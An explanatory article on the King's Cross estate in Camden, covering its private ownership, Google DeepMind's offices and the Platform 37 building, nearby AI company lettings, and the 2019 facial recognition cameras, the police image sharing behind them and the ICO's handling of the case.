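# King's Cross in Camden: Google DeepMind's home, the 2019 facial recognition row and the council's Data Charter

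## How did King's Cross become the home of Google DeepMind?

King's Cross is a district of central London around two railway terminals, King's Cross and St Pancras, mostly in the London Borough of Camden. The King's Cross estate, north of the stations, is a privately owned 67-acre development with offices, homes, shops, an art college and several large squares. Google DeepMind, the AI research laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has its headquarters there. In August 2019 the estate made news when it emerged that its owners had used facial recognition cameras on people walking through. Camden Council later asked a group of residents to write principles for its own use of data.

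### From railway land to private estate

King's Cross was industrial land for most of two centuries. The Regent's Canal opened in 1820, a gasworks followed, and from 1849 the Great Northern Railway built its goods yard and coal depots there. Trade dwindled after the Second World War. By the 1980s the area was known for prostitution and drugs, and attempts to regenerate it in the 1980s and 1990s failed.

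*Head of Portfolio Operations*, a recruitment brochure from the site's owner, King's Cross Central Limited Partnership (KCCLP), traces the area's change to the 1996 decision to bring the Channel Tunnel rail link into St Pancras instead of Waterloo. The landowners at the time, London & Continental Railways and the logistics firm that is now DHL, took on the property developer Argent in 2001. Camden granted outline planning permission in 2006 for about 50 new buildings, 20 streets, 10 major public spaces and up to 2,000 homes. In 2008 the three companies formed KCCLP, which became the single landowner.

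The UK government part-owned the estate through London & Continental Railways until 2016, when AustralianSuper, Australia's largest pension fund, bought the government's 36.5% stake for £371 million, as Estates Gazette reported. AustralianSuper already held 25%. Argent's control ended in October 2021, according to the company records at CompanyTrack's *THE KING'S CROSS GROUP GP LIMITED*. By October 2025 AustralianSuper had 76.4% and Britel Fund Trustees, which holds the BT pension scheme's share, had the rest.

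KCCLP now trades as the King's Cross Group. CoStar News' *King's Cross Group adds to board as it takes on asset management* (2025) valued the estate at £3.5 billion. In October 2025 the group agreed to buy the nearby St Pancras Hospital site, according to Better Buildings Partnership's *Kings Cross Group*.

### Private streets, open to the public

Of the 67 acres, 27 are public space, and more than 19 million people visit each year, according to a 2026 membership notice from the Better Buildings Partnership, a property industry group. Granary Square, the largest of the squares, looks much like any other London square, but the landowner sets its rules. In such places, ordinary council bylaws do not apply, and private security guards usually enforce the landowner's restrictions, according to a 2017 Guardian investigation copied at News Sniffer, a news archive. In Pancras Square, at the southern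 end of the estate, visitors may lie on the grass but may not sleep on it, according to Big Think's account of the Guardian's findings.

Accounts differ on whether Camden council took responsibility for the estate's streets. In virtualhana's blog post *Kings Cross and unprivatised public space* (2006), a consultant who had worked on the scheme's public spaces complained that the press had wrongly grouped King's Cross with privatised developments. The post quotes a Guardian report that Camden had struck a deal with Argent to keep responsibility for managing the streets. Thirteen years later, Sue G. Shepherd's letter to the Camden New Journal, *Camden beware the privatisation of public space* (2019), said the council had not taken its chance to "adopt" the new roads, meaning to take them over as public highways. A blog post and a reader's letter are weak evidence for the terms of a land deal,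 but later events fit the letter better. *Pedalling a vision of perfection* (Gulliver, 2023), a column in the same newspaper, cites a report to a council scrutiny committee about e-bike parking. In 2022 the estate's managers made their own agreement with Human Forest to park its e-bikes on their land, while the council had an agreement only with its rival, Lime.

The council controls the estate mainly through planning, down to small details. Camden Council (2017) approved Argent's new landscaping for Granary Square on condition that the developer submit the specifications of the bollards. In a later decision, the council found their size and design acceptable. The council can also bind a developer through a section 106 agreement, a contract attached to a planning permission, and it did so with the outline permission of 2006. But as long as the owner complies with planning and general law,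 the council does not have a landowner's everyday say over how people may behave in the squares, which guards patrol them or what equipment goes up on the lamp posts.

The Mayor of London has a less direct role. He oversees the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), whose officers have the same powers on the estate as elsewhere in London, and writes the London Plan, the planning policy for the whole city. In the plan's 2017 draft, quoted in Centre for London's *Public London*, he called for "the highest level of public access" in public spaces, whoever owns them, and promised a charter of rights and responsibilities. But planning policy mostly affects new applications, and the estate had received its outline permission in 2006.

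London Society's *Privately Owned Publicly Accessible Space* summarises a debate at which Argent's planning director, Robert Evans, argued that the public was central to how the company had planned King's Cross and ran it. The researcher Erica Belcher reported at the same debate on ten privately owned sites she had surveyed. She found that owners rarely made visitors' rights clear and that staff tended to do what they guessed the owners wanted.

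### Google's two buildings

Google bought a plot beside the tracks into King's Cross station in 2013, a year before it bought DeepMind, as UK20's *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter about British technology, points out. Google therefore did not buy the land to house DeepMind.

DeepMind itself probably arrived in 2016, the year reports usually give, including *King’s Cross* (2026) from the French news site 24matins. Other accounts are consistent with that date. Adam Shepherd's *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents* (2026) says Google has been the sole tenant of 6 Pancras Square, a 13-storey block on the estate, since 2016. Business Quarter's *Google agrees purchase of King's Cross headquarters* (2026) adds that DeepMind teams worked in that building before they moved next door. The evidence for DeepMind's arrival date is therefore secondary reports and Google's date for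 its own move.

The building on the 2013 plot took far longer. Google dropped its first design, turned to the architects Heatherwick Studio and Bjarke Ingels Group, and applied to Camden for planning permission in 2017. Builders placed the final beam in July 2022, when *A milestone for King's Cross* (Harris, 2022), written by the head of Google in the UK, gave 2024 as the expected opening date. The building did not open that year, and a Reuters report in Channel Africa's *Google names London office ‘Platform 37’ in a nod to railway neighbour* mentions delays in the fit-out. On 12 March 2026 Google named the building Platform 37, after the station and after move 37 in the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Human experts at first thought the move was a mistake. The first staff moved in around 30 June 2026, which Building's *Google’s £1bn King’s Cross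 headquarters to open this summer* puts at ten years after the original completion date.

Platform 37 cost about £1 billion. It has 11 storeys and is 330 metres long, which is more than the height of the Shard, London's tallest skyscraper. *Platform 37*, a page by the executive architect, BDP, lists over 60,400 square metres (about 650,000 square feet) of offices for up to 4,500 people. Google's *A space for connection in King's Cross* gives more than a million square feet of offices and shops. The difference is too large for the shops alone to explain, so BDP and Google probably measure floor area differently.

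In November 2026 Google announced that it would also buy 6 Pancras Square from BNP Paribas's asset management arm and a Canadian pension investor. Business Quarter cites a reported price of about £500 million. Google, which began as a tenant in the district, would then own two adjoining buildings in the middle of it.

The ground floor of Platform 37 is to hold the AI Exchange, a public space with free classes, exhibitions and events about AI. In its March announcement, *Platform 37 and The AI Exchange*, Google promised to open it "later this year". Business Quarter still called it "forthcoming" on 25 November, so it had apparently not opened five months after the staff arrived. Google Cloud (2026) also announced the Model Garden, an invitation-only space in the building for its business customers.

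### The firms around it

The Knowledge Quarter is an area covering King's Cross, Euston and Bloomsbury, and also the name of a partnership of organisations that promote the area together. Its members include Google, the University of the Arts London and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre. In practice, people apply the name more widely. UK20 uses it for everything from Synthesia, an AI video company with offices almost at Regent's Park, to the warehouse far up York Way where Wayve keeps its self-driving cars.

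The advertising group Havas came to the estate around 2017, Universal Music in 2018 and the drug maker AstraZeneca in 2022, all before the current rush of AI lettings. Meta also has offices there, and Wayve has been in the area since 2018. Most of the AI lettings of 2026, by contrast, are outside the estate. La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) lists four, and Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft eyes £27m-a-year Belgrove House lease in Knowledge Quarter*, reports a fifth that was still only an offer in late November.

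| Organisation | Building | Square feet | On the estate? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Belgrove House | 180,000 | No | Offer made, November 2026 |
| Anthropic, maker of Claude | 1 Triton Square | 158,000 | No | Leased |
| OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | Regent Quarter | 89,000 | No | Agreed 2026, move due 2027 |
| London Initiative for Safe AI, a nonprofit that houses AI safety groups | Tribeca | 82,000 | No | Agreed 2026, move due 2027 |
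| Scale AI, which supplies training data | 2 Pancras Square | 11,000 | Yes | Leased |

Office space in King's Cross is scarce. The vacancy rate for conventional offices is 0.9%, and prime rents have risen 18% over three years, according to figures from the property agency Knight Frank reported by 24matins. Agents told Ingham that Microsoft might pay up to £150 per square foot for Belgrove House, or about £27 million a year, almost £10 million a year more than the drug company Merck had agreed to pay for the building in 2022. Across London, AI companies took more than 700,000 square feet in the first half of 2026, over twice their total for all of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026).

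### Did DeepMind draw them?

UK20 cites a Financial Times article in which Tim Bradshaw wrote that many people think London has a thriving AI scene because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, refused to move the company to the United States. Bradshaw wrote that they also see his refusal as a big factor in the revival of King's Cross.

The second half of that is hard to reconcile with the dates. By the time Google bought DeepMind, the rail link had been running into St Pancras for more than six years, the art college had moved in, and Google had its plot. The owners of 6 Pancras Square also invested in 2013, and one of them, BNP Paribas's John O'Driscoll, attributed the investment to the district's growing commercial importance and a shortage of comparable offices. A 67-acre site with one landowner and planning permission, next to two main-line stations, is rare in central London. Euston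 Area Plan's *Kings Cross place plan* (2014) already ranked the area among the best connected in the country. Founders today can reach Cambridge in 45 minutes to recruit and Paris in about two hours, according to 24matins, and University College London is close by.

The claim about AI firms is better supported. James Lo, co-founder of the start-up Ethos AI, told UK20 why he chose the location: "All the talent is here – DeepMind, Meta, everybody's here." His co-founder used to be a research scientist at DeepMind. An office broker told the same newsletter that King's Cross used to take the overflow from Shoreditch, the older start-up district to the east, but that the overflow now goes the other way. Trains and universities do not explain that reversal very well, since they were there all along.

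Still, this evidence comes from one founder and one broker, and a firm that moves to be near DeepMind's staff also gets the rail links, so the two motives are hard to separate. Empty buildings also played a part. Anthropic's space at 1 Triton Square is in a block that Meta paid its landlord £149 million to leave in 2023, and Belgrove House was vacant because Merck pulled out in September 2025. Most likely, railways and land would have filled King's Cross with offices anyway, and DeepMind is a large part of the reason AI companies compete for them.

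### What local people got

Camden's residents gained a library and a leisure centre at 5 Pancras Square, where the council also has offices. Google says it has partnered with more than 60 local charities and, over two years, provided virtual work experience for more than 200 students in Camden schools. In 2024 it opened an AI Campus with the council, which gives students free AI lessons. After consulting residents through the charity Camden Giving, it planned over 250 metres of shop fronts, a market hall for small businesses and a community event space for the ground floor of Platform 37. Keir Starmer, then Labour leader and the local MP, praised the building at the 2022 ceremony as "an immense contribution to our community". DeepMind has since worked on PlanAssist, a tool for council use that checks planning applications.

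Housing has been more contentious. In its agreement with Camden, the developer Argent committed to 750 social homes, but it later asked to provide fewer so that it could sell 100 more luxury flats. In 2012 The Independent and the research group Corporate Watch reported that the first allocations of social housing on the estate excluded people with a history of mental health problems, and that the developers and the council had set quotas for homeless and unemployed tenants.

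Other objections concern the estate's character. When Gulliver walked through in 2023, he noted the private guards, the absence of rough sleepers and litter, and the estate's own postcode, N1C. To him it felt like "a limb disembodied from the rest of Camden's body", and he wondered what else its managers had agreed to without asking the borough.

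## What did the facial recognition cameras do, and who knew about them?

It emerged in 2019 that security staff on the King's Cross estate had used live facial recognition on a street open to the public to search for people whose photographs local police officers had given them. Camden Council said it had known nothing about the cameras, and neither had the Mayor of London.

### From a face to an alert

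Live facial recognition software finds each face in ordinary video and turns it into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. As someone walks past, the software compares their template with those already made from the photographs on the watchlist and scores how alike they are. If a score passes a threshold, the system alerts the operator. A person then looks at the two pictures and decides whether they show the same face and whether to act.

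The software therefore has to scan everybody to find a few people. Elizabeth Denham, then head of the ICO, objected to police trials on this ground. In a passage quoted in Dezeen's *London’s King’s Cross uses facial recognition to track visitors*, she called them "the widespread processing of biometric data of thousands of people". Deleting unmatched faces shortens the time an operator holds them, but the software has already scanned them by then.

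A low threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts. Even accurate software can be wrong in most of its alerts, because few of the people it scans are on the list. Suppose 10,000 people walk past, one of them is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. The operator gets about ten false alerts and at most one correct one, although the software has handled 99.9% of the faces correctly. This probably explains much of the 98% failure rate that Privacy International's *King's Cross has been watching you* reports for the Met's trial at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where the system wrongly picked out 102 people. The 98% is the share of alerts that were wrong, and most faces in the crowd set off no alert.

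### Two cameras on King's Boulevard

KCCLP said in a September 2019 statement, quoted by Identity Week, that it had run two facial recognition cameras "covering a single location at King's Boulevard", the pedestrian street from the stations to Granary Square. The software came from the Japanese company NEC, which also supplied the Met and South Wales Police for their own trials. Argent had repeatedly refused to name the supplier. The Met named NEC in October, according to BBC News' *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches*.

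After Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, made a formal request for personal data, Argent told it that at least two security officers confirmed each match, and that one of them was often a police employee. Argent said the estate kept data on matches for up to 30 days and discarded all other scans immediately.

The Metropolitan Police (2019) described the other half of the arrangement that December, in reply to a freedom of information request. Officers were to send photographs by secure email, and the estate was to keep them on a separate server in a secure room that only vetted staff could enter. If the system found a match, a designated contact at the Met would hear of it and could act. These are the operators' own accounts of their rules, and neither side has published records showing whether staff followed them.

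Later evidence supports two cameras, both on King's Boulevard, but the first news reports described a much bigger system. Biometric Update's *London landlord deploys cameras with facial biometric capabilities over 67 acres* described the technology as covering the whole estate, and Dezeen wrote that the estate was using it on the tens of thousands of people who visited each day. The Financial Times, which broke the story, was more careful, reporting that the 67-acre area had "multiple cameras set up to surveil visitors". King's Boulevard is the obvious way into the estate for anyone arriving by train, so two cameras there could still have scanned a great many people, though no one has published a count.

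Accounts of the dates differ. Robert Evans of Argent wrote to the Mayor in August 2019 that the company had introduced the system in 2015 and that construction work had since interrupted it, according to Decision Marketing's *Privacy group urges ICO to spank King’s Cross developer*. Less than three weeks later, KCCLP publicly gave different dates, according to Research Live's *Facial recognition tech ‘not currently used’ at King’s Cross*. The Met has given two further sets of dates for its own involvement.

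| Account | What it dates | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans's letter, August 2019 | The system | Introduced in 2015, off for more than 12 months | Decision Marketing |
| KCCLP's statement, September 2019 | The cameras in operation | May 2016 to March 2018 | Research Live |
| The Met's report, October 2019 | The image-sharing arrangement | May 2016 to March 2018 | BBC News |
| The Met's reply, December 2019 | The sharing of images | October 2016 to April 2017 | Metropolitan Police |

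These can all be true if Argent installed the cameras in 2015 and switched them on in May 2016, and the Met sent its photographs during a few months of a longer agreement. But if the cameras were scanning faces in 2015, they were doing so before the Met signed its first agreement with the estate in 2016.

The stated purpose also changed. Evans told the Mayor that the system was there "to help deploy and direct our estate teams", meaning the owners' own staff. In September the owners said they had used it only to help the police.

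### Three weeks of changing statements

The Financial Times published its report on 12 August 2019. The Register asked the developers how many cameras they had, who supplied them and what the safeguards were (*Plot twist*, 2019). A spokesperson answered none of these questions and sent a statement saying that the estate's cameras "use a number of detection and tracking methods, including facial recognition", with "sophisticated systems" to protect privacy. BBC News' *London mayor quizzes King's Cross developer on facial recognition* reported that Argent also declined to say how long the cameras had been running or what the legal basis was. The statement was in the present tense, so readers had good reason to think the estate was scanning faces that week.

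Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, wrote to Evans to ask how the estate was using facial recognition. He wanted reassurance that the company had been talking to ministers and the ICO about whether this use was legal. He also repeated the call for public access from his draft London Plan. He had no power to order the cameras off, and he called for new laws to clarify how anyone could use the technology.

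Evans replied on 14 August that the two cameras had been off for over a year but that the estate was preparing an upgraded system. City AM's *King’s Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans* reported that the new system would search for "flagged" people, who might be missing or have offended in the area before. It would blur and delete footage of everyone else, and the estate would share information only with law enforcement, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Evans added that an independent company had audited Argent's compliance with data protection law and that Argent meant to work with the ICO before switching anything on. The ICO opened its investigation on 15 August.

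Camden council and an investor in the estate also tried to find out about the cameras. In *Town Hall demands urgent talks with developer over ‘facial recognition' tech use* (Carrier, 2019), the Camden councillor Danny Beales said that the council had been unaware of the system. The council had written to Argent both as the elected authority and as an organisation with its headquarters on the site. The BT Pension Scheme had helped to pay for the development and owned part of it. Its investment manager told the BBC that it was "looking into the reported use of facial recognition" (BBC News, *King's Cross investor seeks facial recognition answers*).

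On 2 September KCCLP published a fuller statement, saying that it had not used facial recognition since March 2018, had deleted the data then, and had never used the system for marketing or other commercial purposes. It said it had since worked on a possible replacement but had stopped. It had "no plans" to bring the technology back "in the meantime", while debate about the law continued, but it did not promise never to use it. KCCLP did not explain why it had switched off the first system. City AM attributed the end of work on the replacement to the ICO's intervention, and the timing fits, since Evans had described the upgrade as a live project less than three weeks before.

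BBC News' *King's Cross face recognition 'last used in 2018'* quotes a job advert for a role overseeing officers across the estate with "CCTV, Face watch and surveillance tactics". After the BBC asked about the advert, that wording disappeared from it. Facewatch is the name of a British company that sells facial recognition to shops, but the advert alone does not show that the estate was a customer.

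### What the police had handed over

In their September statement, the owners named the Met and British Transport Police, which polices the railways, as the forces they had helped. Both forces told the BBC they were unaware of any involvement. British Transport Police told Research Live that it had "not contributed, nor benefited" from the cameras.

The Met had already told the Mayor that it had not cooperated in this way. In July Siân Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, had asked Khan whether the force worked with private companies on facial recognition. She asked after news that police in Manchester had done so with a shopping centre, according to the Enfield Independent. Khan replied in August, on the Met's information, that it had not. OnLondon's *Can we have trust in the Metropolitan Police* says he corrected this six days later, which dates his reply to about 29 August. By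 then the cameras at King's Cross had been national news for more than two weeks.

Khan corrected the record on 4 September, according to The Register's *Oops, wait, yeah, we did hand over photos for King's Cross facial-recog* (2019). He told the Assembly that the Met had "in fact shared images related to facial recognition" with KCCLP, and he apologised to Berry and asked the force for an urgent report. British Transport Police reversed its denial on 5 September, according to Research Live (2019). It said that between 2016 and 2018 its local teams had shared pictures of "a small number of convicted offenders" who often offended or behaved antisocially in the area.

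In its October report, the Met said it had shared seven images, did not believe it had similar arrangements with other private bodies, and had no record of whether the cameras ever matched any of the seven people or whether officers acted on a match. It warned that its findings depended on "the limitations of corporate memory". It apologised again for misinforming the Mayor and the Assembly, and said the mistake happened because officers had made the agreement at "borough level".

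When the Met wrote that "Camden Borough" had entered into the agreement with King's Cross Estate Services, the estate's management arm, it almost certainly meant its own local command. Business Insider took the phrase to mean the London borough of Camden, which would make the council a party to the scheme. But the passage, which Privacy International quotes, is about how the force organised itself in 2016, before it adopted its present local units, and elsewhere the report describes "Camden Police" as providing the images. Khan told the Assembly that the false answer arose from poor communication with the local police command. The Met replied in December that a chief inspector, which is a police rank, had authorised the arrangement. The council had said in August that it knew nothing of the cameras.

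The December reply also helps to show who the seven people were. All the images came from the Met's custody system, which holds photographs of people taken after arrest. The October report says that police had charged, cautioned, reprimanded or formally warned the people in them, but it also describes the images as showing "wanted individuals, known offenders and missing people". A missing person would be in the custody system only after an earlier arrest, so the agreement probably allowed searches for missing people that officers seldom or never made. British Transport Police has not said how many pictures it contributed, so the full length of the watchlist is unknown. It is also unknown whether the estate added names of its own.

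Argent's account is hard to reconcile with the lack of any record of matches. If a police employee often helped to confirm matches, there were presumably some matches, and someone on a police payroll saw them. That person may have worked for British Transport Police, or Argent may have been describing how the system was meant to work more than how it was used. The owners had deleted their data in March 2018, so by the time anyone asked, neither they nor the Met could produce a record.

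The October report revealed a second agreement, which the Met had signed with the estate in January 2019, ten months after the cameras were switched off. The force had shared no images under it. Berry said the force claimed to have included facial recognition by mistake. That is possible, since officers may have copied the old text. But the estate was working on a new system around that time, and the agreement would have let the police supply the estate with pictures.

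The Met then wrote to every local command to rule out local agreements on live facial recognition, according to Sophie Linden, the deputy mayor for policing. A policy in force from 5 September 2019, the day after Khan's correction, barred officers "at present" from working with any private body's system. In its December reply, the Met said it held no documents showing whether it had carried out a privacy impact assessment or looked at one by the estate. It would neither confirm nor deny holding anything beyond what it had disclosed, citing national security and law enforcement.

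### Crime prevention and its critics

The owners and both police forces defended the cameras as a way to prevent crime and keep people safe. British Transport Police called its part "legitimate action", even while correcting its denial. The Met listed protecting vulnerable people among its aims. The details that emerged support this defence somewhat. The system used two cameras and a short watchlist of people the police had already dealt with. A person checked each match, and other faces were deleted immediately. This was a much narrower search than the first headlines suggested. A short list also produces fewer false alerts, because the software has fewer photographs that it could wrongly match to each passer-by.

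The cameras' defenders have not pointed to an arrest, a prevented offence or a missing person found in the 22 months that the owners say the cameras ran. The lack of records also helps the defenders, because nobody can show that guards stopped the wrong person. The BBC noted in *Met Police gave images for King's Cross facial recognition scans* that some systems misidentify women and darker-skinned people more often than others. Nobody can check whether NEC's software did so on King's Boulevard. In February 2020 someone asked the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the official who promoted good practice in public camera systems, how many people the cameras had recognised and how many of those were women or from ethnic minorities. The reply, *SCC/FOI/03/20/OA Information about the deployment of facial recognition technology* (2020), states that he held no such information.

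Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, objected the day after the story broke. In *The Telegraph* (2019), a short post on Big Brother Watch's site, she accused private companies of claiming a right to "secretly conduct identity checks on tens of thousands of us". She also described huge areas of London as "covered with Chinese-style surveillance", which goes well beyond two cameras at one spot. Her complaint about secrecy is much better supported. The BBC twice asked Argent whether it had put up notices about the facial recognition, and Argent would not say.

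Privacy International's main objection was to the partnership itself. It argued that police should be loyal to the public while a company exists to make a profit, so an officer who works with both has divided loyalties. It also rejected the Met's argument that facial recognition was in its infancy in 2016, because an intrusive new technology needs more scrutiny. This is a strong reply, since even the Met's central team for police images didn't learn of the local agreement until September 2019.

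Daragh Murray and Pete Fussey of the University of Essex raised a narrower problem with how people were chosen for the list. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), published a month before the King's Cross story, covered the Met's own trials. Privacy International quotes their warning that "wanted" could cover anyone "from individuals wanted by the courts to those wanted for questioning". They were writing about police watchlists in general, but the Met used the same loose word for the King's Cross images. Seven custody photographs are few enough for a supervisor to justify one by one, but the agreement's categories would have allowed many more. Evans's "flagged" people would have included anyone who had once committed an offence on the site.

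Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was worried about the same gap. Police were supposed to tell him about formal partnerships of this kind, and he had already blocked the one in Manchester. In October 2019 he asked the BBC, "Who is providing oversight to the watch list?" He said he could not answer as a regulator because there were no standards for him to apply.

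## What did the regulator decide, and what has happened to facial recognition since?

The ICO appears to have ended its King's Cross inquiry in 2019 with a private letter to the owners. In 2021 it published general conclusions about live facial recognition outside policing, without naming the estate.

### The inquiry and the outcome letter

When the ICO opened its investigation on 15 August 2019, it called scanning people's faces to identify them "a potential threat to privacy that should concern us all". It expected the operators to have documented why they believed their use of the technology was legal, proportionate and justified (BBC News, *Data regulator probes King's Cross facial recognition tech*). Denham, the Information Commissioner, also demanded detailed information from the organisations involved (Flood, 2019, *ICO launches emergency Kings X facial recognition probe*). Inspectors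 were to visit the site, and the ICO said it would not hesitate to use its powers to punish breaches (The Independent, *King's Cross developers under investigation for scanning public with facial recognition cameras*).

The owners said they had switched the cameras off and deleted the data 17 months earlier, so the inspectors could have examined equipment, paperwork and the plans for a replacement, but not a working system. It is unclear whether the visit took place. In their September statement, quoted by Identity Week, the owners said they were co-operating with the ICO and would not comment further while its work continued.

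On 31 October Denham published a formal Opinion on police use of the technology and said that she would report on private companies separately, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The King's Cross case must have ended by the end of 2019, because *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of freedom of information requests, records a request for the letter in which the ICO told King's Cross the outcome that year. The owners said on 2 September that the inquiry was continuing, so the letter probably dates from the last four months of the year.

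The ICO answered the request on 13 June 2025 and withheld part of the information. The log entry does not include the letter or a reason for withholding anything, so it does not show what the ICO told the owners. The ICO may have had the same reason as in another case, when someone asked for the letter that closed its investigation of Facewatch, the company that sells facial recognition to shops. It blacked out passages that Facewatch had supplied in confidence because the law prohibited it from disclosing them, whatever the public interest.

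### Six cases closed without action

Denham published her conclusions about use outside policing in June 2021, in the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021). This was another Opinion, which sets out how the Commissioner interprets the law and may guide her in later cases. It drew on 14 examples from six completed investigations and nine impact assessments from industry, with one example in both groups. Eleven of the 14 involved surveillance, in settings including shops, museums, transport hubs and open public spaces.

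Operators often gave too little thought to whether the scanning was necessary, proportionate and fair. Their signs and privacy notices were often inadequate, and some told the public nothing. Some repeated suppliers' accuracy figures without understanding where they came from. In a statement quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation of organisations using live facial recognition technology in public spaces*, Denham said that none of the organisations under investigation could fully justify what it had done or planned, and that no system that went live had fully complied with data protection law. All six organisations had stopped by then, so the ICO gave them advice and closed the cases with no further action.

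King's Cross was very probably one of the six. The ICO had publicly announced that investigation and sent an outcome letter before the Opinion came out, so it would have been odd to leave it out of a count of completed cases. Several details of the six cases also fit King's Cross. Some fell under the older Data Protection Act 1998, some involved systems that had run for many months or even years, and organisations had assured the ICO, where relevant, that they had deleted their biometric data. If so, the ICO judged that the owners' system had not fully complied with the law but took no enforcement action against them.

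In one of the 14 examples, a local police force had supplied more than 50 images of missing people and people publicly wanted for suspected offences. That is far more than either force said it had given King's Cross, so the passage probably concerns another site.

The 1998 Act applied to King's Cross because the cameras stopped in March 2018. Its replacement, the Data Protection Act 2018, took effect that May together with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and neither applied to earlier conduct. The older law was much weaker. Its list of sensitive data covered health and criminal offences but not biometric data, and it did not require impact assessments. The maximum fine was £500,000, and the ICO could impose one only for a serious breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The maximum is now £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

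Decision Marketing mentioned claims that the facial recognition system was fully compliant with GDPR. Those claims could be true only of the planned replacement, because GDPR did not yet apply when the cameras were running.

### What the Bridges case settled

Denham relied heavily on a court case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who had challenged South Wales Police for scanning his face in public. The High Court ruled for the force on 4 September 2019, the same day Sadiq Khan corrected the record about King's Cross.

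In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed part of that ruling. It found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to search for and where, that its impact assessment was deficient, and that it had not done enough to check the software for bias. It did not accept that the scanning had intruded disproportionately on Bridges himself. The objection to discretion would apply at least as strongly to King's Cross, where a chief inspector had authorised the sharing of images and the agreed categories included "known offenders".

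Denham applied one of the High Court's conclusions to private landowners, although the courts had not been considering them. The court had found that software processes a person's biometric data even if it finds no match and deletes the template within moments. Argent's assurance that it discarded unmatched scans immediately therefore helps to show restraint, but the law still applies to those scans.

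### Would the cameras pass the 2021 tests?

The ICO has not published an assessment of King's Cross against the tests in its Opinion, which interprets a newer law that did not apply to the cameras. The independent analysis below applies those tests to the public facts as if the system were running under that law.

An operator first needs a lawful basis. Consent would not work on King's Boulevard, because it is a main walking route from the stations and Denham wrote that choosing to enter a place is not enough. Eight of the 14 examples relied on "legitimate interests", and the estate would probably have done so too. Under that basis, the operator must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's interests and rights must not override it. Preventing crime is a legitimate purpose, and the law also lets an operator pursue someone else's interests, including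 those of the police. But the operator has to specify the purpose, and the owners gave two different ones in 2019. Documents from 2016 would have to show which one they had chosen.

A biometric template made to pick someone out is "special category" data, so an operator needs both a lawful basis and one of a list of extra conditions to process it. The ICO had seen operators outside policing rely only on "substantial public interest", which includes preventing or detecting unlawful acts and safeguarding people at risk. The estate's search could plausibly have qualified under the first of these. The estate would usually have needed a written policy on how it handled such data, and the custody photographs would have brought in further rules on criminal offence data, but a careful operator could meet these requirements.

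Necessity is much harder to establish. The scanning has to make a demonstrable contribution to its purpose, though it need not be indispensable, and the operator must have good reasons for rejecting less intrusive methods. The Met supplied seven photographs and British Transport Police a small number, so the obvious alternative was to show them to the guards and the staff watching ordinary cameras. The owners could reasonably argue for a trial on the grounds that people tire and miss faces in a rush-hour crowd, while software checks every one. But after 22 months they would have needed results to support that argument, and neither they nor the Met has produced a record of a single match.

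The scanning was proportionate only if its purpose was important enough to justify the intrusion, and the evidence on that is mixed. The estate limited the scanning to one location and kept unmatched scans only briefly, and British Transport Police said its offenders often misbehaved in the area, so there was some reason to look for them there. But the system ran for almost two years on a busy street, and Denham wrote that watchlists of people suspected of minor offences are less likely to be proportionate. A search for someone wanted for a serious assault would be much easier to justify than one for someone known for antisocial behaviour. The public descriptions of the photographs are too vague to show which kind of search this mostly was.

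The cameras would almost certainly fail on transparency. Operators should put up prominent signs, ideally where people will see them before entering the area, saying that live facial recognition is in use, why it is used and how people can exercise their rights. Adapting a standard CCTV sign is unlikely to be enough. People on a watchlist should also know that they are on it, unless a legal exemption applies. Argent would not say whether it had put up notices. If it did, they were probably not prominent, because Camden Council has offices on the estate and knew nothing of the cameras, though its staff would have walked past the signs for 22 months.

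The last main test is an impact assessment. Denham thought that almost any use of live facial recognition in a public place would need one before it started, and that the operator should normally find some way to consult the public. If a high risk remains that the operator cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before switching the system on. Evans said an independent company had audited Argent's data protection, but an audit can take place after a system is running, whereas an operator is supposed to use an impact assessment to decide whether to run it. It is unknown whether Argent carried one out.

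It is also unclear who was the "controller", the party responsible for the data. If police direct a private operator to search for people, the police may become the controller, and the stricter rules for law enforcement then apply. The owners' claim that they used the system only to help the police supports this interpretation. But the estate owned the cameras, held the photographs on its own server and had its own guards check matches, so it was more likely a controller in its own right.

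On these facts, the operator could have shown a lawful basis for the system, but probably not that it was necessary or transparent. Better signs could have cheaply fixed the lack of transparency, but a system that finds nobody is hard to justify as necessary, however openly it runs.

### Was closing the case enough?

Decision Marketing reported in September 2019 that Big Brother Watch wanted the ICO to punish the developer severely. The ICO had good reasons not to. The scanning had ended long before the inquiry, the data was gone, and no one had identified a person the system had harmed. To impose a fine under the 1998 Act, the ICO would have had to show that substantial damage or distress was likely. The owners had also dropped the replacement system, which was the part of the affair the ICO could still influence. Advising six organisations and publishing a detailed Opinion for everyone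 else was a sensible use of the regulator's time when the technology was new.

An operator that expects this treatment has little reason to ask permission first. It can run a system for two years, stop when a journalist finds out, and face no penalty. The law normally requires the operator to delete the data, but this also leaves an investigator with less to examine.

Denham's Opinion described cases in which regulators elsewhere had been firmer. Sweden's regulator fined a local authority for using facial recognition to track school attendance, and the Dutch regulator formally warned a supermarket. In Canada, three privacy commissioners investigated the shopping mall owner Cadillac Fairview. They named the company in their published findings, one of which was that shoppers would not reasonably have expected the scanning.

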